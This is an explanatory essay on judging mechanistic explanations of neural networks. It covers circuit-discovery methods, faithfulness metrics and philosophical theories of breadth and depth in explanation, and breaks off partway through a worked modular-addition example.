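# Breadth and depth in judging mechanistic explanations of neural networks

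## What does a mechanistic explanation claim, and what makes one broad or deep?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that explains the behaviour of neural networks by examining the computations inside them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying those computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The field exists because developers design the training process, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights, but nobody writes the algorithm that results, and it can be quite unlike the one a person would use. For example, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap round as hours do on a clock. The network used a Fourier transform to add, which researchers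 worked out only afterwards and could not have learned from its answers alone.

A mechanistic explanation claims that certain internal parts of a network, working in a certain way, cause a behaviour. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) treats this as the narrow technical meaning of the word. It excludes tests that only compare a network's inputs with its outputs, and findings that some internal activity correlates with a concept. Some researchers also require a complete causal path from input to output, and by that standard many well-known results are incomplete. For instance, induction heads are parts that help a model continue a repeated pattern such as "ABABA" with "B" by finding what followed "A" earlier. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises the repetition and how it gets from the earlier "B" to the prediction.

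Sharkey and colleagues add the practical condition that someone who understands a network can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other goal, such as controlling it. A mechanistic explanation therefore implies checkable predictions about what the network will do when a researcher changes one of its parts or gives it a new input.

### The parts of a transformer

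Most current work concerns language models built on the transformer, a network design that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For every token the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which it updates layer by layer. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, a 2024 survey, writes the update at each layer as a plain sum:

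new state = previous state + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several attention heads working in parallel. Each head takes in the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds a result to the current one, so heads are the parts that move information from earlier positions to later ones. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block takes in only the vector at its own position, transforms it and adds the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) explains that a head in an early layer can affect a head in a later layer through this shared vector, because what the early head adds remains available to later layers.

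The additive design makes this research practical because each part contributes a separate term to a sum, so an experimenter can remove or replace one term and leave the rest in place. The design also creates many connections, since each part can connect to every later part. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which circuit researchers have studied more than any other model, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. That makes only 156 parts, but 32,491 connections if each head's three inputs are counted separately.

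An explanation can use heads and MLP blocks as its units, or it can divide an MLP block into thousands of neurons, each of which computes a single number. The size of the unit is the explanation's granularity. Smaller units are not always clearer. A single neuron is often polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads can be polysemantic too. A popular remedy is to train a small auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the model's activity as a combination of a few learned features from a very large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. However, the re-expression loses information. When researchers substituted a dictionary of 16 million features for part of GPT-4's activity, the model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.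 The choice of unit therefore remains unsettled, and most circuits in the literature still consist of heads and MLP blocks.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

Researchers nearly always begin with a task, a behaviour defined by a set of prompts and correct answers. One much-studied task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with the indirect object, "Mary". A circuit is a small set of components and connections said to produce the model's behaviour on the task. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe the usual target as the smallest such set that behaves like the whole model on the task. The circuit is distinct from the mechanism, which is the computation that the circuit carries out, and different circuits may carry out the same computation.

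An experimenter tests whether a component belongs to the circuit by ablation, which means removing the component's contribution and watching the output. The three common replacements for that contribution are zero, the component's average output over many prompts, and its output on some other prompt. Zero may push the network into a state that it never reaches in normal use, and then the output can collapse even if the component was unimportant. Chan and colleagues argued in 2022 that averages also take the network too far from states it could reach, and that values from another prompt are therefore better. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report this argument and also prefer values from another prompt, because more interpretability projects had used them.

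Using the output from another prompt is a form of activation patching. For the sentence about Mary and John, Hanna and colleagues make the other prompt by changing the second "John" to a third name, say "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely as answers. The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Testing one attention head then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the altered prompt and record the head's output.
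2. Run the model on the original prompt, but at that head insert the recorded output.
3. Let all later layers compute as usual from the changed value.
4. Compare the score with the score of an undisturbed run on the original prompt.

If the score drops from 4.0 to 2.5, the difference in that head's output between the two prompts accounted for 1.5 of the model's preference for "Mary". The reverse experiment inserts the head's original output into the run on the altered prompt and measures how much of the preference returns.

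Patching can only detect what differs between the two prompts, so its results depend on how the altered prompt is worded. A head that helps the model recognise that some name must come next will give much the same output on both prompts, so patching will miss it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, that the altered input largely defines the task. If the experimenter swaps in a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one rather than producing the right name.

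Testing 32,491 connections one at a time is slow, and larger models have many more, so researchers have automated the search. Conmy and colleagues' method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts at the output and works backwards. At each component, it patches the incoming connections one at a time, measures how far the model's predictions move, and permanently removes a connection if the movement stays below a threshold. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each patch instead of testing each one separately. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) run the model once on each prompt and make one backward pass to get the gradient, which is how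 steeply the score would respond to a tiny change at each connection. They multiply this slope by the actual difference between the two prompts at that connection, rank all connections by the size of the product, and keep the highest. The estimate is wrong where the slope is flat at the original prompt but a larger change would matter. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the slope at several points between the two prompts, usually five, in a version called EAP-IG after the older technique of integrated gradients.

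Estimates of individual effects are often poor. On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between estimated and measured effects (an R² of 0.27, where 1 would be perfect). Yet across their three tasks, EAP recovered circuits from earlier studies better than ACDC did, presumably because identifying the important connections takes less precision than measuring each one. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the rest of the network responding nonlinearly to a change in the patched component. Their correction for this reduced the error by up to 82 per cent in Llama-3.1 8B. It therefore makes sense to estimate every effect first, then correct or directly test the connections the explanation depends on.

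### How closely a circuit matches the model

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. The usual measure is faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit score − ablated score) / (full score − ablated score)

Here the full score is the undisturbed model's score, and the ablated score is the model's score with every component ablated. If the full model scores 4.0 on the indirect-object prompts, the fully ablated model scores 0.5 and the circuit scores 3.3, the circuit recovers 2.8 of the 3.5 points between the ablated and full scores, so its faithfulness is 0.80. Faithfulness is 0 when the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model and 1 when it matches the full model's score.

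Faithfulness can also exceed 1. Some components work against the correct answer, and a circuit that leaves them out may score 4.7, which gives a faithfulness of 1.20. Whether that is good depends on the researcher's aim. Mueller and colleagues distinguish finding the components that help the model answer correctly from accounting for everything the model does on the task, including its mistakes and the components that work against the correct answer. Higher faithfulness is better for the first aim, but the target for the second is 1, so 1.20 is as far off as 0.80.

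A circuit's size also matters, since a "circuit" that contains the whole network has a faithfulness of exactly 1 and explains nothing. One solution, used in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), is to look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. Mueller and colleagues instead measure faithfulness at many sizes, from a thousandth of the connections up to all of them, and average the distance from 1, so 0 is the best score. On the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small open model, EAP-IG scored 0.02 and a random choice of connections scored 0.72.

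Oddly, exact patching of each connection scored only 0.49 there. This may be partly because the researchers ran it on fewer examples to save compute. They also suggest a more fundamental reason, which is that the method tests connections one at a time, and the effect of removing many at once need not equal the sum of the separate effects. In GPT-2 small, the exact method did very well on the same task, and Hanna and colleagues found it clearly better than EAP-IG. It therefore makes sense to measure the faithfulness of each circuit rather than trust any search method by default. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition that used the same benchmark, describes good results from combining several methods and from discarding components whose contribution was unstable. However, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that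 the faithfulness score itself can change considerably with small changes in how researchers carry out the ablation.

### Breadth

Breadth is the number and variety of behaviours and inputs that an explanation accounts for. People use the word for at least three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

An explanation may be broad in that it holds across different inputs to one task. The indirect-object sentences can vary in names, objects, places and word order, and a circuit that works for one pattern may fail on another. Mueller and colleagues guard against the simplest version of this failure with a private test set whose names and objects don't occur in the public sentences. They also phrase each arithmetic problem in six ways.

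Explaining several tasks with one circuit is a broader and larger claim than explaining a single task. For example, GPT-2 small can complete a span of years, and it can also complete "The ring's price ranges from $1741 to $17" with a higher number. A researcher might attribute both completions to the same circuit. Sharkey and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as driven by the hypothesis that networks generalise because they reuse computation. If that hypothesis is right, a catalogue of unrelated circuits, one per task, would miss the reuse that lets networks generalise.

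The broadest explanation would cover all the text a model handles. Researchers have come close to the equivalent in tiny networks trained on a single operation, where they could describe the algorithm for every input. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues judged this intractable for language models and said this was why the field works on individual tasks. How much breadth an explanation needs depends on its purpose. Sharkey and colleagues think that monitoring a model for one kind of behaviour may require understanding only a narrow range of inputs, whereas a formal proof about its behaviour might require understanding the entire range.

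They distinguish all this from the share of the network that an explanation describes. The distinction matters because someone could attach a short label to every head in a model and still be unable to explain a single behaviour from start to finish.

### Depth

Depth is how fully an explanation describes what each part does, and therefore what would happen if parts or inputs were changed. The shallowest explanations only list the components and connections that matter. ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG stop at this level. They produce a diagram with a faithfulness score but, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, do not automate describing what the parts do.

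At the next level, the researcher assigns each part a role. Conmy and colleagues describe how Hanna, Liu and Variengien did this for the year-span task in 2023, finding early components that respond to the starting year, "17" in the example above, and later ones that raise the logits of the years after it. A role goes beyond location because it can be wrong in more ways. For example, if the later components really favour greater years, changing the starting year should change which answers they favour, which a researcher can test. A role is weaker if it describes only which inputs activate a component, because that rests on correlation. Also describing what the component passes on, and to which other components, commits the researcher to a causal claim.

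The deepest level is the algorithm that the parts carry out together. At this level, the researcher claims that the network follows a procedure with specific intermediate steps. Mueller and colleagues tested whether models add two-digit numbers by the procedure taught at school, carrying a 1 when the units add up to more than nine. There is a 1 to carry in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47. If some part of the network holds this carry, then patching that part from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. They searched for such a part with a method that learns where in the network's activity a given variable might lie. At the best layer, the model's answers after patching matched the school procedure in 65 per cent of cases for Llama-3.1 8B and 35 per cent for Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model from Google. For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm first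 finds the position of the right answer and then fetches its letter. The same search method reached 84 per cent or more for both steps in Llama.

The search may have failed to find the carry because the models add in some other way, as the network with the Fourier transform did, or because the carry exists in a form that the search could not isolate. Either way, the test shows that a claim about a model's algorithm is much more open to refutation than a claim about where the computation happens. A list of important heads would have been compatible with the school method and with most of the alternatives.

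Mechanistic explanations are often broad without being deep, or deep without being broad. Suppose one researcher identifies a set of heads that preserves a model's performance on ten tasks, with a faithfulness of 0.80 on each, but can say little about what any head computes. Another researcher explains only the indirect-object sentences, also with a faithfulness of 0.80, but can state the role of every head, the algorithm they carry out, and the answer the model will give when the names are swapped. Both explanations may be true of the same network, and since their faithfulness scores are equal, preferring one would require some other justification.

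## What do theories of explanation say about breadth and depth?

Philosophers of science disagree about what makes one true explanation better than another. Some judge an explanation by how many different facts it derives from a few principles, which favours breadth. Others judge it by how well it identifies the causes and parts that produce a particular effect, which favours depth. Their examples come mostly from physics and biology, but both views apply fairly directly to neural network circuits.

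### Many facts from few principles

Unificationism is the view that science explains by deriving many facts from few principles. *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (Friedman, 1974) argued for it with the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules. Physicists can use the laws of mechanics to derive the Boyle-Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. If they could derive nothing else, Friedman argued, they would only have replaced one unexplained fact with another. But the same laws also yield how fast gases diffuse, how much heat is needed to warm them, the orbits of planets and the fall of bodies near the Earth. People who accept the laws of mechanics therefore have to take fewer independent facts as given, and for Friedman this reduction is the essence of scientific explanation.

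By Friedman's standard, then, nobody can judge an explanation in isolation. Suppose a researcher shows that three heads cause GPT-2 small to complete the indirect-object sentences, and that these heads do nothing else of interest. The researcher has replaced an unexplained fact about the model's answers with unexplained facts about three heads. This would be worthwhile if the same facts about the heads explained the model's behaviour on several other tasks. But an explanation can unify facts within a single task, for example if the heads' roles also imply which mistakes the model makes and how its answer changes when the names are swapped.

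Counting the facts that an explanation covers runs into the conjunction problem. Joining Boyle's law and Kepler's laws with the word "and" makes one statement from which both follow. The statement covers gases and planets but explains neither. The equivalent in interpretability is to combine the circuits for the indirect-object task and the year-span task and call the result one circuit. The combined circuit covers both tasks but explains no more than the separate circuits did. A search method can produce such a combination by accident if its prompts activate two mechanisms.

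Friedman's solution was to count only claims that people could accept on separate grounds. One claim is acceptable independently of another if there could be enough evidence for the first that was not also enough evidence for the second. Astronomical observations can establish Kepler's laws without establishing Boyle's, so the joined statement still counts as at least two claims. To find out whether a statement S explains anything, one collects its independently acceptable consequences and asks whether adding S makes the count smaller:

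count(consequences of S, together with S) < count(consequences of S)

Newton's laws pass this test because adding them to the list makes the laws for gases, planets and falling bodies redundant. The joined statement fails because adding it leaves the count unchanged. The union of two circuits fails for the same reason, since an experiment on indirect-object prompts could establish everything the union implies about that task without settling what it implies about year spans. A claim about a shared head might do better if evidence from one task also supported a prediction about the other.

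Friedman admitted that he had little to say about what makes grounds separate. Philip Kitcher also objected in 1976 that good explanations often combine several laws, each with its own evidence, and that Friedman's definition excludes such explanations. Circuit explanations usually have this form, because separate experiments support the role of each head and the behaviour follows only from all the roles together.

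Kitcher's version of unificationism, proposed in 1981 and developed in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), counts patterns of reasoning instead of claims. A pattern is an argument with blanks in it, such as "organisms with two copies of A develop P", plus instructions for filling the blanks, in this case with a gene variant and a trait. A set of patterns unifies more if it yields more conclusions, if it contains fewer patterns, and if the patterns are more stringent, meaning they restrict more tightly what counts as an instance. For example, "a head finds the last place where the current token occurred and copies the token that followed it" is more stringent than "early components detect something and later components use it", which would fit almost any behaviour of a transformer.

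Requiring stringency adds some depth to unificationism because it rules out patterns that are broad only because they are vague. Kitcher also required people to apply a pattern wherever it fits, so someone who uses a pattern to explain the orbit of Mars must accept the same explanation for Venus. But he deliberately left open how to weigh the number of conclusions against the stringency of the patterns, which anyone choosing between a broad explanation and a deep one needs to know.

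Gijsbers (2011) shows in *Explanation and determination* that Kitcher's scoring also has a loophole. Any pattern can be replaced with one that derives each of the same conclusions from itself. The replacement is just as stringent and yields just as many conclusions, but it explains nothing. A circuit explanation can come close to this, for instance if it attributes the correct name to "the circuit for producing the correct name". Kitcher added a rule to exclude such patterns, but Gijsbers argues that the rule also excludes ordinary logical inferences and still admits "A is bigger than the Moon, therefore A is bigger than the Moon". He finds a scoring system by Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert, who count premises, more promising. In their system, deriving an observation from the rest of what one accepts raises the score, and adding a new underived hypothesis lowers it. A hypothesis that accounts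 for only one observation lowers the score overall, so inventing a role for a head to explain a single prompt would be a mistake.

Unificationists also have trouble explaining the direction of causation. One can calculate the length of a tower's shadow from the tower's height and the sun's position, or calculate the height from the shadow, but only the first calculation is an explanation. Kitcher held that people regard the tower as the cause because derivations from height to shadow belong to the most unified system of beliefs. Gijsbers argues that unification cannot produce this asymmetry. Interpretability researchers don't need unification to determine the direction of causation, because they can patch an early component and observe whether a later one changes.

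Gijsbers concludes that unification is neither necessary nor sufficient for explanation. People can explain a surprising event by citing something at least as surprising, which leaves them with no fewer surprises. He thinks unifying power matters only as a reason to believe an explanation. This seems right for circuits. If an attention head appears to do the same thing in ten tasks, researchers have more reason to think they have described its role correctly. But the reason the model answered "Mary" on a particular prompt is the same whether or not the head has other uses.

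### Causes, parts and what-if questions

Causal accounts start from a particular effect. James Woodward argued in 2003 that an explanation should let someone answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. It must therefore describe relationships that a person could, at least in principle, use to change the outcome. On this account, the tower's height explains the shadow's length and not the reverse, because making the tower taller lengthens its shadow, but the tower stays the same height when the shadow lengthens towards evening.

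Carl Craver's 2007 account of explanation in neuroscience adds a requirement about parts. Craver is one of the new mechanists, philosophers who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), hold that explaining an outcome means describing the organised parts that produce it, usually including the steps between input and output. A randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how, and a high faithfulness score for a circuit has the same limitation.

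Craver's test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism is that changing the part should change what the whole does, and setting the whole to work should change what the part does. Researchers can check the first condition by ablating an attention head, and the second by comparing the head's activity on prompts that call for the behaviour with its activity on prompts that don't.

Mechanists disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. The Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse describes channels opening and closing in the cell membrane but does not specify the molecules responsible. Craver therefore considers it a "mechanism sketch" and not a full explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, or at least not harm it.

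Neural networks give the critics a good example, because every detail is available. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider a record of every calculation a network performs on an input. This record is causal and perfectly accurate, but it is useless for most purposes because it is as complicated as the network and treats every input separately. So depth cannot simply mean the amount of detail.

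In 2008, Michael Strevens proposed a rule for deciding what an explanation should leave out. The rule starts with all the causal influences on an event, then removes or weakens every detail that the event does not depend on. An explanation of why a window broke can omit the exact shape of the pieces, and an explanation of why a model preferred "Mary" to "John" can omit the exact size of the preference. But Strevens would not let a single explanation cover both windows broken by rocks and windows broken by sonic booms, because the physical processes are too different. This restriction is another answer to the conjunction problem, and it would keep two circuits separate if they reached the same answer through different computations. However, Strevens relies on fundamental physics to decide which processes are similar enough, and interpretability has no agreed equivalent.

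A companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), adapts the mechanist standard to networks. It defines an explanation as explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it implies at each layer match the model's activations over a given set of inputs. This is stricter than ordinary faithfulness, which compares only final outputs. For example, the school procedure for addition matches the outputs of any model that adds correctly, but it is explanatorily faithful only if the model also carries the 1. Mueller and colleagues' patching experiment left in doubt whether the model it tested does so.

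### Depth as the range of changes an explanation survives

Christopher Hitchcock and Woodward proposed in 2003 that one generalisation explains more deeply than another if it holds under a wider range of interventions. For example, near the ground and ignoring air resistance, the distance in metres that a dropped object falls is 4.9 times the square of the time in seconds. This rule still holds if the time changes (until the object lands) but fails if someone drops the object from much higher up. At a height equal to the Earth's radius, gravity is a quarter as strong, and the object falls only about 1.2 metres in the first second. Newton's law of gravitation includes the Earth's mass and the distance from its centre as variables, so it gives the right answer at both heights and would on the Moon too.

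Depth in this sense is partly breadth over possible changes to the system under study, which Hitchcock and Woodward distinguished from breadth over many different systems. For example, an account of the indirect-object task that predicts the model's answer only when the names are swapped is less deep than one that also predicts what happens when a researcher adds a third name or ablates a head, even if neither account applies to any other task.

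Language models blur this distinction, because a new task is only a new set of prompts for the same network. One claim about GPT-2 small is that certain late components favour numbers greater than the number the early components have detected. If this holds for spans of years and also for prices, the change of task is one more change under which the generalisation holds, so the extra breadth is also extra depth. An account that used one circuit for years and an unrelated one for prices would also hold under this change, but only by switching between two generalisations. Judging depth by the range of changes alone does not exclude such an account, so this criterion needs a restriction like Friedman's or Strevens's.

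The measure also cannot rank every pair of explanations. If one explanation holds under changes of wording but not under the ablation of an attention head, and the reverse is true of another, neither range contains the other. A researcher would have to decide which changes matter more before calling either one deeper.

### Must breadth cost depth?

Richard Levins, a population biologist, argued in 1966 that modellers cannot maximize generality, realism and precision all at once. A complete model of an ecosystem would need too many measurements and contain equations too hard to solve, and even a solution might mean nothing to its reader. Biologists therefore sacrificed one aim for the other two. Those who managed fisheries wanted realistic and exact predictions for particular stocks, so they gave up generality. Levins preferred to give up precision and ask only whether a quantity would rise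 or fall across a wide range of species. A detailed circuit for one sentence pattern resembles the fisheries model, while a rough claim that induction heads continue many kinds of repeated patterns is closer to what Levins wanted.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied in 1993 that this sacrifice is not logically necessary. For example, a model of population growth that allows for crowding includes the model without crowding as a special case. It therefore covers more populations and is more realistic, and its predictions are equally exact once its parameters have numerical values. Levins answered that he had been describing the choices working scientists make rather than proving a theorem.

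Both sides have a point, but the practical one probably matters more for circuits. An explanation can be both broad and deep, as Newton's mechanics was. Researchers can also record every activation in a network exactly, so measurement limits them less than it limits ecologists. But they still have limited time and a limited ability to follow complicated accounts, and working on a tenth task leaves less time to find out what the heads do in the first.

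### The explanatory virtues framework

Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to bring these considerations together in one list of criteria. They were responding to a case in which two research groups proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same algorithmic task, although both explanations appeared valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw their criteria from several traditions in the philosophy of science and call them explanatory virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. To qualify as mechanistic, an explanation must be falsifiable and describe a causal chain of real entities inside the model. The virtues then help researchers choose between explanations that qualify.

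Four of the virtues have formulas that separate how well an explanation E accounts for observations one at a time from how well it connects them. If the observations are x₁ to xₙ, and P(x | E) is the probability that E gives to x, then:

descriptiveness = log P(x₁ | E) + … + log P(xₙ | E)

co-explanation = log P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) − descriptiveness

Descriptiveness is high when E makes each observation likely on its own. Co-explanation is the extra probability that E gives to the observations occurring together. The two add up to the logarithm of the probability that E gives to all the data, so they divide one total into two parts. Both apply to data already in hand. Their counterparts describe what an explanation commits itself to before the data arrive:

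power = expected value of descriptiveness

unification = expected value of co-explanation

The expected value averages over the observations that might occur if E is true. An explanation has high power if it makes definite predictions about individual observations, and it unifies if it implies that observations will occur together.

An ablation experiment illustrates the formulas. Suppose a researcher ablates a component and checks whether the model can still perform tasks A and B. One hypothesis is that the tasks share a mechanism, so the model will fail at both or neither, with equal probability. The rival hypothesis is that the model has a one-half chance of failing at each task, independently of the other.

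| Result of the ablation | Probability if the mechanism is shared | Probability if the tasks are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks break | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Neither task breaks | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Only A breaks | 0 | 0.25 |
| Only B breaks | 0 | 0.25 |

Under both hypotheses, each task has a 0.5 probability of breaking. If both tasks break, descriptiveness is therefore log₂ 0.5 + log₂ 0.5 = −2 bits for either hypothesis. The hypotheses differ in co-explanation, which is log₂(0.50/0.25) = 1 bit for the shared hypothesis and log₂(0.25/0.25) = 0 bits for the independent one. If the researcher thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand, the odds are now two to one in favour of a shared mechanism.

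If only one task breaks, the shared hypothesis is false, because it gave that result a probability of zero. A more cautious version might allow for some noise, with probabilities of 0.45 for "both", 0.45 for "neither" and 0.05 for each of the mixed results. It would gain slightly less than the strict version if both tasks broke, about 0.85 bits, but a mixed result would only lose it 2.3 bits, not refute it. Before the experiment, the strict version has a unification score of 1 bit and the cautious one about 0.53. Claiming a closer connection therefore increases both the possible gain and the possible loss.

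The formula also handles the conjunction problem fairly well. If an explanation consists of two unrelated accounts, the probability it gives to both sets of facts together is the product of their separate probabilities, so the co-explanation between them is zero. But the amount of co-explanation depends on what counts as one observation. An account of a single task has none if each observation is a whole task, but may have a great deal if each observation is the answer to one prompt.

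The formula doesn't capture why the observations are connected. The ablation might have pushed the network into an abnormal state in which it can do nothing properly. This hypothesis of general damage may assign the same probabilities as the hypothesis of a shared mechanism, in which case it scores the same 1 bit when both tasks break. The shared-mechanism hypothesis also scores 1 bit when neither task breaks, even though the component may be irrelevant to both. To separate these possibilities, the researcher would need other tasks as controls, or a test of what the component contributes to each task.

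Co-explanation can also fall as an explanation gets deeper. If a researcher works out what the component does and can say with certainty, before the ablation, that both tasks will break, then the probability of each result is 1, and so is the probability of the two together. Co-explanation is then log₂(1/1) = 0. Yet this is clearly the better explanation, and its total score of 0 bits is higher than the −1 bit of the vaguer shared hypothesis. Co-explanation is 0 because the detailed account already predicts each result with certainty, so the connection between them can't make them any more probable. Choosing explanations by co-explanation alone would therefore be a mistake.

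Conspiracy theories illustrate the opposite danger. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Wojtowicz and DeDeo, who found that such theories tend to be unusually descriptive and co-explanatory, since a hidden plot can connect any number of stray facts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi object to them mainly because they are not simple. The framework therefore includes simplicity, which can be measured, for example, by the length of an explanation's description. It also includes fruitfulness, the probability that an explanation gives to data that were unavailable when it was devised.

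A further virtue is being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. If k(E) is a measure of the explanation's complexity, E is hard to vary when no small edit would increase

log P(data | E) − k(E)

A Greek myth attributes winter to the goddess Demeter's sadness while her daughter is in the underworld, but a story about other gods could give the same prediction. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace, because it also implies that the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere. Similarly, if a researcher could swap the roles assigned to two attention heads without changing any prediction, the role descriptions would contribute nothing to the predictions.

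Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that interpretability methods often neglect four virtues: simplicity, unification, co-explanation and the use of general laws. They judge that circuit research does well on accuracy and causal explanation, but that researchers concentrate on individual circuits and usually give no special credit to explanations of related tasks that share components. Sparse autoencoders do somewhat better on co-explanation, because one dictionary of features must account for all the activity at a layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn against cataloguing endlessly, like a biologist who names every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how beetles evolved. They mention induction heads, which models appear to reuse in many tasks, as a counterexample within the field.

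Two people produced these ratings by applying a three-level rubric to four kinds of method, one of which turns explanations into formal guarantees about a model's performance. The ratings are their judgements of what the methods reward, and other readers might score some methods differently. Still, the criticism that circuit research has rarely looked for explanations shared between tasks is convincing. A low score for the methods does not show whether networks contain many such explanations, which is an empirical question.

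## What must a thorough explanation of one behaviour show?

The most detailed explanations in mechanistic interpretability each cover a single behaviour. Two have become standard references, one on how GPT-2 small picks a name to finish a sentence and the other on how a tiny network does arithmetic. In both cases, researchers described what the parts do, then tested the description by changing the network in specific ways. However, a dispute over a closely related arithmetic task shows that a detailed account can pass many such tests and still misdescribe the mechanism.

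### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small completes indirect-object sentences, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". A person could find the answer by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that the model does much the same with 26 of its 144 attention heads.

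They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later part of the network, but path patching changes it only for a chosen recipient, so it reveals which heads depend on which. The 26 heads fall into seven classes:

1. Three duplicate token heads operate at the second "John". They attend to the first "John", meaning that they take most of their information from that position, and signal that the name has occurred before.
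2. Two previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the word after it.
3. Four induction heads use that information to find the first "John" by a different route, and send a similar signal.
4. Four S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) carry these signals to the end of the sentence, where the model must predict the next word.
5. Three name mover heads attend to names in the sentence and copy them to the output. The signals from the S-inhibition heads steer them away from "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".
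6. Two negative name mover heads do the reverse and lower the logits of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the penalty for confident mistakes.
7. Eight backup name mover heads contribute little until someone ablates the regular name movers, and then they take over.

Earlier researchers had found that induction heads continue a repeated pattern. On the text Wang and colleagues studied, these heads unexpectedly mainly indicate a position, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how they do so. A head's established role on one kind of text may therefore be a poor guide to what it does on another.

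### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria. Let F(M) be the whole model's average score, again the correct name's logit minus the other name's. Let F(C) be the circuit's score when every head outside it is ablated. Let K be a set of heads in the circuit, and v a single head.

faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small

completeness: |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small for every K

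minimality: for each v there is some K for which |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large

The circuit scored within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it kept 87 per cent of the model's performance. Unlike the usual measure of faithfulness, this percentage does not subtract the score of a fully ablated model. The ablation replaced each head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, so the circuit explains only which name the model prefers.

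The completeness criterion tests whether an explanation has missed redundant parts of the model. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one. Either would be perfectly faithful, but a researcher who had found only one would wrongly predict that removing it destroys the behaviour. The criterion therefore requires the circuit and the model to behave alike when the same heads are removed from both.

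A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The gaps were small when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. They then ran a greedy search, adding heads one at a time to the set being removed to make the gap as wide as possible. The gap reached 3.09, almost as much as the model's entire score. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the explanation was missing.

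The circuit passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low. Every head changed the score by at least 1 per cent of the model's total in at least one test, and two of the backup heads changed it only from 0.45 to 0.41.

Comparing the full circuit with a simpler one shows why faithfulness alone was not enough. The simpler circuit had 13 heads and left out the backup and negative name movers, among others. It came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the full circuit, but removing random sets of heads or whole classes of them quickly showed that it was incomplete. The two circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search. The full circuit's 13 extra heads clearly improved the explanation but left it far from complete.

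### Adding with sines and cosines

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave a much fuller account of a much smaller network, a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It was trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. For example, 50 + 80 gives 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113.

The network places numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. Imagine 113 equally spaced places around the circle. At frequency k, each number n goes k × n places round from the start, passing the start as often as necessary. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, it adds 50 and 80 as follows:

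1. The number 50 goes 700 places round, which is six full turns and 22 places. The number 80 goes 1,120 places, which is nine full turns and 103 places. The network stores each position as the cosine and sine of its angle, roughly 0.341 and 0.940 for 50, and 0.849 and −0.528 for 80.
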